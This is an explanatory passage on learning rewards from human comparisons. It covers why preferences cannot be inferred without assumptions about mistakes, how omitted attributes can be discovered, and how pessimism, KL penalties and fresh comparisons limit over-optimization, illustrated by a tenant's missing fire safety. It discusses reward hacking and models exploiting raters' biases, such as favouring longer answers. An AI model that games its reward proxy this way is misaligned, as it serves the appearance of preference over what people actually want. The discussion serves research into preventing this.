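Even unlimited data on what people choose may not be enough to determine what they want. Suppose raters usually pick the longer of two answers. They may want more detail, or they may be mistaking length for quality, and both explanations fit the comparisons equally well. A longer answer serves them better in the first case but exploits their mistake in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person with reversed utilities comes from a proof that this ambiguity applies to all behaviour. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, the process that turns that reward into actions. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe. Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, but here some of the simplest are absurd. One is that the person plans perfectly and wants only to do whatever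 she does. Another is the reversed case, in which her wants are the opposite and she always chooses the action that satisfies them least. A realistic account, with ordinary preferences and a list of human biases, is probably longer than either, so favouring short descriptions would not lead a learner to it.

The result means that a learner must assume something about how people make mistakes, but the assumption can be modest. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the perfectly bad planner. A learner can also study mistakes where the goal is known and assume that people make similar ones elsewhere. For example, Thomas and colleagues used gambles in which one option is plainly better to help estimate how often online participants were guessing.

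Asking people which of their choices they regret could help too, though a learner would have to assume that their answers are honest and well informed. Standard reward models rely on a much stronger, usually unstated assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula treats every mistake as random, so any consistent bias becomes part of the learned preference.

### Finding out about omitted attributes

The most direct way to fill a gap in the data is to vary the missing attribute on purpose. No number of ordinary comparisons would show whether fire safety matters to the tenant. But if she compared two flats that differed only in fire safety, with £5,000 spent on one and £1,000 on the other, she would pick the safer one 77% of the time. Twenty such comparisons would have about a 70% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that fire safety matters to her.

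Correcting the data on a single attribute can help a lot. It did when Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that differed in refusals, but they already knew which attribute was causing the problem.

Developers can also ask people which features matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had participants compare mushrooms with six features, and asked some of them to describe which features had decided their choice. The learner treated the unmentioned features as irrelevant to that choice, and created extra comparisons by swapping those features between the two mushrooms. With 12 people per condition, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, especially when only one feature mattered. It didn't significantly increase participants' time or frustration.

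The participants were applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study doesn't show that people can report their own priorities. The people who picked their eight most important attributes of national parks seem to have reported theirs poorly. People are also unlikely to mention an attribute that has never varied. The tenant would say she chose a flat for its light and quiet, and wouldn't mention fire safety. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair, so they at least don't invent flats with no fire safety and assume that she would accept them.

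### Uncertainty, limits and new comparisons

A learner that detects that it has no data on an attribute can allow for the possibility that the attribute matters. Suppose the builder's learner assigns a 50% chance that fire safety matters as much as light and quiet, and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. It would maximize √a + √b + 0.5√c by spending £4,000 each on light and quiet and £1,000 on fire safety. The true value of this plan is 5.00, compared with 4.24 for the learner that ignores fire safety. A more cautious learner, which scored each plan by its improvement over the original in the worse of the two cases, would choose the even split, which has a true value of 5.20.

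Versions of this idea have worked on language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that scoring answers by the low end of a predicted range made one reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimistic scores, or groups of reward models, reduced over-optimization. All of these methods work only if the model's representation includes the missing attribute. If every reward model in a group lacks the concept of fire safety, their scores will agree but be wrong.

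Another option is to limit optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the theorem's setting, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed. The builder would then keep £5,000 of fire safety, and the tenant would get the original plan, with no loss or improvement. Attributes that nobody has listed are hard to hold fixed, so developers usually limit how far the language model can drift from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

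Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates guarantee improvement if the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing, and each new proxy contains the attributes that currently benefit the person most per unit of resources. At the builder's starting point, these attributes are light and quiet. Once all three amounts are equal, the guarantee ends, and it is time to stop or choose a new proxy.

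Fresh comparisons help but don't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on updated feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. According to *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), collecting data during training improves coverage but takes more computation. The paper's method encourages the language model to produce unfamiliar answers while people are still available to judge them.

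The tenant's case shows how informative such comparisons can be. The learned reward predicts an 80% chance that she will prefer the final flat, which has no fire safety, to the original. She would actually prefer it only 31% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons between the two would reveal the error. But this works only if she can see what has changed. If she views the flat on a bright, quiet afternoon and doesn't notice that the fire doors are missing, she will choose it, and the new data will reinforce the learner's error.
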